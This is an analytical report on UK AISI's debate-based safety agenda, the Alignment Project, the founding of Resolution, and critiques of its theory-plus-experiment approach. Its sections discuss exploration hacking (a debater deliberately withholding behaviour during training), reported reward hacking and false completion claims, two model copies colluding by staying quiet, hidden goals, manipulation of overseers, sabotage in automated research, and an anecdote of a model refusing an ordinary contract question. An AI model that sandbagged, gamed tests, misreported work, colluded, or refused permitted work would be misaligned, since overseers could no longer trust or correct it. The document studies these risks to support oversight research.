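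In the earlier example, 40 of 60 studies found a drug effective. If μ gives each study equal weight and ε is 10 per cent, Bob can overturn the judges' opinion of six studies. That leaves 34, still a majority, so Alice wins. If ε is 20 per cent, he can overturn 12, which leaves 28, and she loses. An argument that a program works because all ten of its parts are sound fails even at 10 per cent, because Bob needs to overturn only one judgement. The rule therefore favours arguments with plenty of independent support, much as stability does.

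The result depends heavily on the choice of μ. Suppose there are 60,000 medical studies and people are wrong about at most 10 per cent of them. Bob can now overturn 6,000 judgements, including all 60 in this debate, and Alice can't win. Without the rule, the same distribution creates the opposite danger, because a trained debater might steer towards the few kinds of question on which people are nearly always wrong. Developers could instead measure ε on the questions that come up in debates, but they could then infer little about it from people's accuracy on ordinary questions.

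The rule is also impractical because Bob could never list in advance every answer he would reject. Irving's solution, adapted from cross-examination, is to save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate and ask Cliff about each question as it arises. The system also asks Cliff about random questions to check that he does not reject too many. But Cliff would have to think through the entire debate before it began, which could be very hard, and Irving did not know how to build him up gradually instead.

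In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how an experiment could measure ε when nobody knows the right answers to many of the questions. He added that the questions relevant to any one debate may be a tiny fraction of the total, as in the example with 60,000 studies. The reply suggested having teams of experts spend much longer on some of the questions, which gives some idea of the ordinary judges' error rate if μ is known. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. The second method would give a usable value for ε, but no reason to think that people's real error rate is below it.

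Experimenters can look for ways to reduce the errors. UK AISI suggests giving more weight to confident judges, pooling several judges' opinions, letting judges discuss a case first, and giving them more time. It also asks whether people with AI assistants tend to ignore the assistants' advice or follow it blindly. Carro and colleagues' later experiment with weighted votes is an early sign that such methods can help human judges.

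Other results have been discouraging. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show simple oversight protocols succeeding. The human evaluators knew things the models did not, which probably contributed to the good results. People will lose that advantage as models learn more.

UK AISI's sketch limits the system to AI research partly because the team expected people to be less biased there. A year later, Bowkis and colleagues, who include three of the sketch's four authors, argued that alignment research is full of tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They expect training to make this worse, because the mistakes that remain will mostly be those that reviewers are least likely to catch. AI systems may also make kinds of mistakes that people don't, and systems with the same weights and training data may all make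 the same mistakes. Both views can be right, since the sketch covers AI research in general, but the company it describes would probably also want to use the system for alignment research.

### Exploration hacking

A model is exploration hacking when it avoids a behaviour during training so that training cannot reinforce it. For example, Bob may notice the indemnity in the supply contract but never mention it, because he doesn't want developers to train him to point out such things. To the judge, the contract appears to have survived an expert's scrutiny. After a while the rewards stop changing, just as they would if both debaters were playing as well as they could.

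Theorems about equilibria don't apply to this case because they assume that each player takes any available improvement. The first claim of the safety case therefore needs what UK AISI calls an exploration guarantee, evidence that the debaters are not passing up large rewards. The team prefers this to looking for signs that a model is secretly pursuing its own goals, because such signs are hard to define precisely and whether a model could earn more reward is a clearer question. The answer is useful only if the reward is worth having, so the first claim depends on the second.

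Learning theory can prove that training gets close to the best solution, but usually only for convex problems, whose graph has a single valley, while a neural network's has many. UK AISI hoped for more from singular learning theory, which studies models where many different weight settings produce the same behaviour. Researchers might use it to find new training data that would change a model's reward unusually fast, which could mean the model has been avoiding something. UK AISI also asked complexity theorists for a debate protocol in which holding back does not work. One idea was to let debaters extend an answer that is correct but not the best available.

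UK AISI proposed several experiments:

- Train a model to engage in exploration hacking on purpose, then see which methods prevent it.
- Let a weaker but trusted model try each task many times and keep its best attempt. If the trusted model finds a winning objection in 30 debates out of 100 and the stronger model in only ten, the stronger one may be holding back.
- Train another model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.
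- Stop training Alice and continue training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, she was probably not exploration hacking.

The last test is weaker when both debaters are copies of one model, because Bob may be holding back for the same reasons as Alice. The trusted model can show that a stronger model missed something only if the trusted model can find it.

The team believed that exploration hacking is the main obstacle to reaching an equilibrium, but called this "mostly a hunch" and also left the evidence box for it empty. In 2026, Resolution, a research organisation that Irving and others founded that year, wrote that asymptotic guarantees of safe behaviour existed for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks. The theorems about debate published in 2026 do not provide such guarantees for neural networks.

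### The Alignment Project

The agenda depended on persuading specialists from other fields to work on its problems. UK AISI already had a fund that gave academics and non-profits up to £200,000 each, as its *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* describes. To support research on a larger scale, it launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the project began with more than £15 million and offered grants of up to £1 million. Amazon Web Services promised up to £5 million in computing credits. The other partners included Anthropic, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the charity Schmidt Sciences and two British research funding agencies.

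Alongside the launch, the team published lists of research questions for each discipline. According to UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, these run roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. Complexity theory is near the theoretical end, with questions about what a protocol can guarantee. The reinforcement learning list combines proofs about training with tests of trained models, and the cognitive science questions are about human judges. The same gap often appears in several lists. Stability, for example, appears as a problem in complexity theory and as experiments with language models and with people. Some lists are much more detailed than others, but the team said this mostly reflected what it had worked on so far, not which fields mattered most.

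The advisory board has a similar mix. It includes Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who helped to invent interactive proofs; Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher; Marcelo Mattar, who studies psychology and neuroscience; and Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the 2018 amplification paper. Another adviser, the computer scientist Andrea Lincoln, explains on UK AISI's website that she favours provable guarantees because training searches for whatever earns reward, and any safety method has to withstand that pressure.

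In February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined the project, bringing its total funding to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of this, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The team shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

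The three grants that UK AISI chose as examples are not mainly about debate:

- LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, is building a system called Scientist AI. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules, incentives and information could shape the behaviour of AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget.
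- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which would make it easier to predict what a model will learn.

The last of these comes closest to the debate safety case, because the case requires a way to predict where training will settle. It also illustrates an advantage of Pfau's approach. He expected most of the same subproblems to arise with other oversight methods, so work on them would remain useful even if debate failed. By October 2026 the projects had been running for less than eight months, too short a time to judge whether outside specialists can fill the gaps.

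The government had announced a second round of grants for summer 2026, but by August UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely that year.

### Resolution and what remains at the Institute

In 2026 Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, left with Pfau and other members of the Alignment Team to start a non-profit research organisation. They founded it with Daniel Murfet, the head of research at Timaeus, and other researchers from that group, which applies singular learning theory to alignment. They launched it as Sequent but soon renamed it Resolution.

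Resolution keeps the agenda's combination of theory and experiment but puts both in one organisation. It aims to prove asymptotic guarantees under certain assumptions about training, then bring real training closer to those assumptions. It doesn't expect to prove guarantees for neural networks themselves. The founders want specialists in different fields to work together because each may have what another lacks. For example, scalable oversight researchers can provide a training game with a safe equilibrium, and learning theorists may be able to determine whether training will reach it. UK AISI had hoped outside researchers could work on such problems separately, but Resolution's founders think separate groups exchange ideas too slowly, perhaps every six months, when superintelligence may be only a few years away.

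The founders also want AI systems to do much of the research, and think that theory would make this safer. If automated researchers produce many results, people will need ways to reject the bad ones, and they can use both proofs and experiments to do so. The founders acknowledge the problems that Bowkis and colleagues describe and are not confident that automation will work in time. They do not think any one of their research directions is highly likely to succeed.

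Irving and his colleagues decided against joining an AI company. They believe most safety research at the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all empirical. An independent organisation would also find it easier to warn people if it found only obstacles.

Resolution planned to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million and to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. It later announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how many people Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. The grant is several times the size of the whole Alignment Project. Coefficient Giving confirmed it six weeks after the first conversation.

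UK AISI still expects to run further academic grant programmes, and the 60 projects it chose in February 2026 have their funding. It is unclear how much of the Alignment Team remains, since more of its researchers followed the founders to Resolution. The Alignment Project had offered grant holders help from the team's researchers throughout their work, but some of the people who designed the agenda have left.

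## The critics of pairing complexity theory with experiments

UK AISI and Resolution combine proofs about idealised training with experiments on real people and models. Critics object that the proofs are unnecessary, that they concern the wrong thing, or that they will come too late. Some of the most detailed criticism comes from people who have worked on debate, including Geoffrey Irving.

### Does good behaviour generalise on its own?

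Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that he and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, had sketched out a disagreement on blackboards at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. By his account, Amodei believed that if developers train a model on plenty of good behaviour and then scale it up, the larger model will behave well too. Anyone who believes this has little need for theorems about debate, because people can supply the examples of good behaviour and companies are building larger models anyway.

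The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that a model learns something general from its examples, more like a character than a set of separate habits. The second is that this character will persist once the model is more capable than the people who supplied the examples.

Experiments give the first assumption some support. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving himself cites work by Owain Evans and others on emergent misalignment. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code without disclosing it, the model also began to praise dictators. OpenAI has found that good behaviour can spread similarly. Models seem to learn from human writing that some traits go together, so training that changes one trait changes others.

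Irving doubts the second assumption. He told 80,000 Hours that he expects behaviour to shift when models pass human ability, and that none of today's training data comes from beyond that point. His example of generalisation going wrong is Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from about 2022. The team first trained it mainly to answer factual questions, and it was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. After they also trained it to write poetry, it still answered factual questions without racism but readily wrote horribly racist poems.

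His interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that Sparrow was a weak model, and that a much better one would surely understand that the rule covers poems. Irving replied that Claude Fable, a leading model of 2026, had just refused an ordinary question about his rental contract, mistaking it for something like a cyberattack. He accepts that generalisation probably improves as models do, but thinks the companies rely on it too much. Neither anecdote settles the matter. In both, a model misjudged an unfamiliar request, and anybody could see the mistake.

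Go is a closer parallel. Irving told 80,000 Hours that a program trained only against an opponent of fixed strength learns moves that work on that opponent, then loses badly to a strong one. He has noticed the same thing in his own play after too many games against beginners. A human judge's strength is also fixed, so a model trained against her for long enough may learn what she will accept, and the difference between that and good work grows as the model improves.

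Reed also raised an argument, which he attributed to Irving's former DeepMind colleague Rohin Shah, that companies will mostly train models on tasks that last a week, or at most a month. A plan to take over the world would need longer than that to succeed, the argument goes, so models will not learn to make such plans. Irving replied that a plan lasting several years can consist of steps that each take less than a week.

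Bowkis and colleagues cite a 2026 interview with Amodei for the related claim that models will become more skilled at tasks nobody can check if companies keep training them on a wider range of tasks, mostly with checkable answers. They answer that models' success at writing is poor evidence for this, because people can judge writing well enough to train a model on it directly. A model can also become more skilled without behaving better. For example, it could become excellent at spotting the indemnity in a supply contract without becoming any more likely to mention it.

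Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic with Amodei, takes a more cautious view in issue 461 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, than the one Irving attributes to Amodei. Clark thinks today's systems are somewhat aligned, and that this is more or less fine because the industry has learned to notice failures and work on them. But he wants better methods before AI systems build large parts of their successors, so he welcomed the new organisation that became Resolution.

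Reward hacking has not disappeared as models have improved, although developers have tried hard to remove it. Bowkis and colleagues report, from the companies' own documents, that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time when the coding task was impossible, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29 per cent of samples. These figures are partial evidence against a strong version of Amodei's view, but they describe failures that somebody could detect. Even if the next models scored zero, that would not show how they behave on work that people can't check.

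### Equilibria that training may never reach

Most theorems about debate describe an equilibrium. Real training may not get there, however good the equilibrium is.

A small game shows the difference. Alice can hide an unfair clause in either half of a contract, and Bob has time to read only one half. At equilibrium, each picks a half at random, and Bob catches her half the time. Suppose instead that whoever loses a round switches halves for the next.

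| Round | Alice hides the clause in | Bob reads | Result | Who switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First half | First half | Caught | Alice |
| 2 | Second half | First half | Missed | Bob |
| 3 | Second half | Second half | Caught | Alice |
| 4 | First half | Second half | Missed | Bob |

The fifth round is the same as the first, so the cycle repeats forever. Bob still catches Alice half the time, and his average reward is exactly the equilibrium value. But whenever the developers stop training, the Bob they have always reads the same half, so any opponent who knows which half can beat him every time.

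Players this simple are easy to fix, and training methods for neural networks are more sophisticated. But nobody has proved that these methods work in a game as large as debate, as UK AISI concedes in its agenda. Resolution calls a method like debate useless if its equilibria are safe but practical training can't reach them.

Irving defended simplified theory in a keynote talk in October 2025, which Edmund Lau wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. Physicists proverbially assume that a cow is a sphere, and economists assume that people are perfectly rational. These deliberately wrong models isolate one feature of a complicated system so that researchers can prove something about it, then check whether the result holds in the full system. A complexity theorist's model of machine learning may show which problems are tractable but leave out why training neural networks works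 so well in practice.

This is a good defence of the method, but debate lacks the final check. Physicists can test a simplified model against measurements, whereas nobody can yet tell how far a pair of trained debaters is from an equilibrium. Until somebody can, researchers can infer little about the debaters themselves from a theorem about good equilibria.

The theorems currently give better reasons to reject a training method than to trust one. Irving told 80,000 Hours that some training methods may have no good equilibrium, so that a system trained hard enough would almost certainly behave badly. A proof of this would be a reason to reject the method, even if nobody knew how close training would get to an equilibrium. UK AISI already uses theory in this way. In its agenda, it predicts on theoretical grounds that obfuscated arguments will keep debate from converging to approximate honesty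 unless someone changes the protocol.

Researchers could measure the gap in debates small enough that they can calculate the equilibrium. They would train networks on the game, compare the result with the calculated equilibrium, and check whether the gap widens as the game gets larger. The indirect evidence so far is mixed. Google DeepMind's solver stayed accurate when it trained against a critic, but Guan and Hou's much smaller models did not respond to the rewards as the theory assumes.

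### Is debate aimed at the right thing?

When UK AISI posted its agenda online, one commenter did not expect debate to work but liked the agenda because many of its subproblems would be worth solving either way. The commenter objected to the agenda's plan to define vague concepts precisely before applying them. That can work for a small concept, but "systematic human error" may be nearly as large as the whole alignment problem.

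The commenter asked which errors would not be systematic in a sufficiently detailed model of a person. A lay reader may miss the indemnity on page 60 because she is tired or the word is new to her. Other readers in the same position would probably miss it too. If all such mistakes count, a definition would have to cover every way people's judgements can differ from the truth. The commenter thought researchers should study how to build up such concepts gradually and safely, or how to get them from other systems that have learned them.

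In its reply, UK AISI previewed Irving's rule for avoiding systematic errors, which assumes a limit ε on how often people are wrong instead of defining their errors. The commenter's objection would still be decisive if the realistic value of ε were so large that honest debaters could almost never win.

Julian Michael, who ran some of the most successful debate experiments, accepts that debate may make models truthful but denies that this would align them. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, he describes an opposing argument he has heard, that people can ask a truthful model what the right thing to do is and it will tell them. Michael thinks this argument substitutes an ambitious claim for the modest one that oversight can reach any conclusion a sufficiently dedicated and thoughtful person would reach. The modest claim does not imply that anyone can supply a training signal for questions about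 what a particular person really wants.

Michael identifies two gaps. One, which he calls the specification gap, arises when users leave out some of what they want. Suppose a buyer asks a model for a supply contract with the strictest possible penalties for late delivery. Debate can help an overseer decide whether the draft meets that request. But if the buyer also wants to stay on good terms with the supplier and didn't think to say so, the overseer cannot reward the model for respecting that wish.

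Asking the buyer to judge the drafts herself doesn't fully solve the problem. The debaters would need to know her values to tell which arguments matter to her, and the next buyer's values will differ. Developers also need a model of the judge to make training affordable. They can plausibly build one around shared standards of evidence, but not so easily around the wishes of every future user.

The second gap, which Michael calls the idealisation gap, remains even if the buyer says exactly what she wants, because she may want the wrong thing. She may insist on harsh penalties today and regret them when her only supplier goes bankrupt. Ideally, a wiser version of her would be the judge, but no such person exists. Michael says that researchers have no idea how to bridge this gap.

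Michael proposed an experiment called specification sandwiching. A person starts with a naive idea of what they want, and an AI system helps them think it through and write a better description. The method succeeds if the person later agrees that the new description is better. When an audience member asked how anyone would know that it really was, Michael conceded that a system might manipulate people into agreeing. He thought researchers would have to work out when to trust such agreement.

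UK AISI does not claim that debate would solve alignment, which is the claim Michael's objection refutes. Its sketch excludes questions about values, and its agenda treats honesty as a first step. UK AISI also notes that an honest AI researcher could still be wrong. The objection matters more if developers extend the method from questions of fact to open-ended instructions, where the two gaps would appear at once.

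Another objection is that debate does not address a model's inner goals. Debate rewards a model for winning, but the model may learn some other goal that produces the same behaviour in training. It could then abandon the debate when that goal required something else. Developers could give Bob tools to inspect Alice's internal workings and see whether she is deceiving the judge, but the tools would help only if he wanted to expose her.

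Irving replies that a debater with bad goals may be harmless if its opponent gains by exposing it. He gave 80,000 Hours the example of Robert Moses, the New York official who drafted state laws with trick clauses that gave him power. Nobody noticed the clauses until the laws had passed. A second Moses, opposed to the first and equally good at reading bills, would have pointed them out. But unlike the two Moseses, two copies of one model may share a goal and do better by keeping quiet.

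*Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* accepts that oversight based on a model's outputs is insufficient and proposes to combine it with methods that look inside the model, which could catch a model that has learned a shortcut. Those methods also need output-based oversight, because a researcher who finds an unusual internal pattern still has to decide whether it is good or bad. The combination is sensible, but it makes the safety of debate depend on a second unfinished field. The most direct test would be to run UK AISI's proposed experiments on model organisms with debate as the alignment method.

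### What can tests on today's models confirm?

A successful experiment on current systems may confirm very little about a theory of superhuman ones. Supporters of the pairing largely agree, and UK AISI gave a similar warning about sandwiching.

Irving told 80,000 Hours that there are three ways to learn about future systems before they exist, which he calls buying the future. Each has a different blind spot:

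- Companies train the most capable models they can and experiment on those. The models are real, but they have not yet passed human ability in general.
- Researchers design a small experiment to reproduce one obstacle that they expect later. They may miss obstacles that they did not expect.
- Theorists write down a mathematical model of a superhuman system. They can learn only about features that they put into it.

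The second way has worked at least once, when OpenAI's debates between people exposed obfuscated arguments. The physics puzzles used in those debates were far from superhuman, but they had the important feature, an argument too complicated for either debater to check.

That experiment found a failure, and Irving and Askell had already argued that failures with human debaters are easier to believe than successes. Small experiments can therefore give strong evidence against a protocol but only weak evidence for it. The critics are right that experiments will not confirm that debate works for superhuman systems. Experiments can still show theorists which assumptions are false, if experimenters look for failures as well as gains in average accuracy.

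Bowkis and colleagues suggest a way to make the tests harder while researchers still know the right answers. Researchers could take projects that finished after a model's training data ends, so that the model has not seen the results. They would give the model the notes and code from partway through and see whether it makes sound decisions about what to do next. This would test judgement on real research, which is much closer to the intended use than a reading-comprehension question. It would still be limited to what people have already discovered.

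### Can the work finish in time?

The strongest argument that theory is too slow rests on Irving's own forecast. He told 80,000 Hours that he thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within about two to three years, though he hopes it will take longer. The first debate theorem is already eight years old, and Resolution acknowledges that no existing non-profit working on alignment theory has yet affected how companies train their largest models.

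One reply is that theory does not always progress steadily. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* points out that public-key cryptography rests on a few ideas, chiefly that some mathematical operations are easy to perform and hard to reverse. It estimates that people have spent only a few thousand person-years on alignment, mostly on a handful of approaches, so a newcomer from another field might find something important quickly. This is possible, but the example comes from a list of successes, and complexity theorists have been trying to separate P from NP since the early 1970s without succeeding.

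Resolution's main answer is to have AI systems do much of the theory. Irving told 80,000 Hours that theory may be easier to automate than experiments because a computer can check a proof. Developers can reward a model for each correct proof without asking a person whether it looks convincing. He also thinks the companies neglect theory because decades of machine learning and frequent new successes have taught them that experiments work, which has little to do with theory's merits.

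Joe Carlsmith makes a broader case for optimism in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He is most hopeful about research that people can evaluate with experiments, formal methods or both. He argues that if AI systems can do a great deal of this research, the results should help people automate the more conceptual work safely.

There is now some evidence for the first half of this plan. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI systems worked on ten known problems whose severity was measurable with public benchmarks or automated auditing tools. The comparison group was 28 people who each had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on the relevant problem. But the paper warns that its results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. It also did not test whether the improvements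 would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

Irving also co-wrote the main argument against relying on such a plan. In it, Bowkis and colleagues describe a chain in which each generation of AI systems helps people assess whether the next one is safe. They are concerned that a safety assessment could be wrong even though every person and AI system involved finds it convincing. They leave aside two obvious ways for the chain to fail, sabotage by the systems and a failure to find any solution.

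Small risks add up over a chain of assessments. If each assessment has a 95 per cent chance of being right and the chances are independent, there is only a 77 per cent chance that the first five are all right. After one mistake, a misaligned system would also help write the next assessment.

Science usually recovers from its mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, which nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in because they thought light needed something to travel through. Later experiments and a better theory corrected them, and the delay did no great harm. But someone who wrongly believes that a superintelligent system is safe may deploy it, and may then be unable to correct the mistake.

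*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at UK AISI, explains why automation could leave safety research behind. Capabilities researchers can try an idea, measure the result and adjust, but safety researchers cannot safely give a model the chance to seize power to see whether it would. Automation may therefore speed up both kinds of research, with a larger effect on the dangerous work of improving capabilities.

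Proofs remove part of this problem. A computer can check whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not whether the assumptions describe debates between real models. Resolution says that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions. In the case of prover-estimator debate, an automatic checker would probably have rejected the faulty first version of the main theorem, but it would not have raised Barnes's objection that the protocol does not solve her 2020 examples.

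Resolution aims to catch more mistakes by using proofs and experiments as separate filters. Suppose automated researchers produce 1,000 wrong results and each filter catches 90 per cent of them. About ten will get through both filters if their errors are independent, but 100 will if both miss the same results. The filters could miss the same results if the theorem and the experiment were based on the same misleading idea of what a debate is. The pairing is most useful when different people, or very different models, produce the proof and the experiment.

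Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that could show how serious the problem is. In one, a team instructs an AI system to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team tries to find the errors with AI assistance. They also suggest having one system condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and another try to predict the original findings from those studies alone. If the second system succeeded, people would have much less to check and fewer overlapping sources of error to account for.

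The discussion of *Automation collapse*, an online article about checking automated safety research through experiments, suggests that if somebody had a convincing argument that people can recognise correct automated work, it might also apply to a simpler arrangement, in which people design more of the structure and can analyse it more easily. According to the discussion, nobody has a well-developed argument of that kind yet.

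Irving's other answer is to make more time. He told 80,000 Hours that companies should already have slowed down. Even a temporary pause would help, he said, because the safe training methods may be two to ten times slower than the unsafe ones, and a company using them could not keep up in a race. More time would help whether or not automation works, but getting it depends on governments and companies rather than theorists.

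### Adversaria and Basinland

How much these objections matter depends on what kind of problem alignment is. In his 2025 keynote, Irving described two possibilities. He borrowed the approach from Russell Impagliazzo, a complexity theorist who in 1995 imagined five worlds, each with different answers to open questions about which problems are hard.

*Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* describes a world it calls Adversaria, where alignment is a security problem. There, a capable system will find and exploit any difference between what its developers asked for and what they meant. A defence has to hold in the worst case, and a partial solution may be dangerous because it makes people feel safe.

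In Basinland, alignment is difficult, but nothing is working against the developers. Training has many basins of attraction, some good and some bad. A system near one tends to move further into it, as water runs to the bottom of a valley. If developers get a system close enough to a good basin, further training and help from AI systems can move it the rest of the way in. Several partial solutions may then add up to a complete one.

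Most of the objections are stronger in one world than in the other:

| Objection | In Basinland | In Adversaria |
|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour generalises, so theory is unnecessary | Mostly right, if training starts near a good basin | Wrong, and dangerous to rely on |
| Training may never reach an equilibrium | A near miss may be good enough | The system can exploit the difference |
| Debate leaves hidden goals untouched | Other methods may make up for it | One hidden goal may defeat the whole scheme |
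| Tests on today's models show little | They may show which basin training is heading for | A system may behave well only until it can afford not to |
| Theory is too slow | Engineers can make progress without it | True, but faster methods may not be safe |

Amodei's position, as Irving reports it, suits Basinland, and the case for proofs is strongest in Adversaria. But proofs are also least sufficient in Adversaria, because every theorem about debate leaves something out, such as how networks learn or which mistakes people make, and a capable system there would look for those omissions. A theorem that is only approximately true of real training would be more reliable in Basinland, where it is less needed.

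Irving does not claim to know which world this is, and how developers train and deploy AI systems may help determine it. He seems to hope it is Basinland. He told 80,000 Hours that if developers have to specify a superintelligent system's goals precisely, they will not manage it in time. They need a target large enough to hit and a process that corrects some of their mistakes.

He also described an experiment that might help to tell the worlds apart. Researchers would train a small model many times, saving perhaps 1,000 versions of it to map where training branches towards good or bad behaviour. They could then test which branch different training methods take. If small changes early in training usually made no difference to the outcome, that would suggest Basinland, at least for small models. A model that behaved well on every branch until it had something to gain would suggest Adversaria.

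*Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* argues that the research would be worthwhile even if every method failed, because there is no widely accepted argument that alignment is either easy or hard. Good evidence that it is hard could influence when companies deploy systems and how much time governments try to secure. Li and colleagues' 2026 proof of a limit on black-box protocols is a small piece of such evidence.
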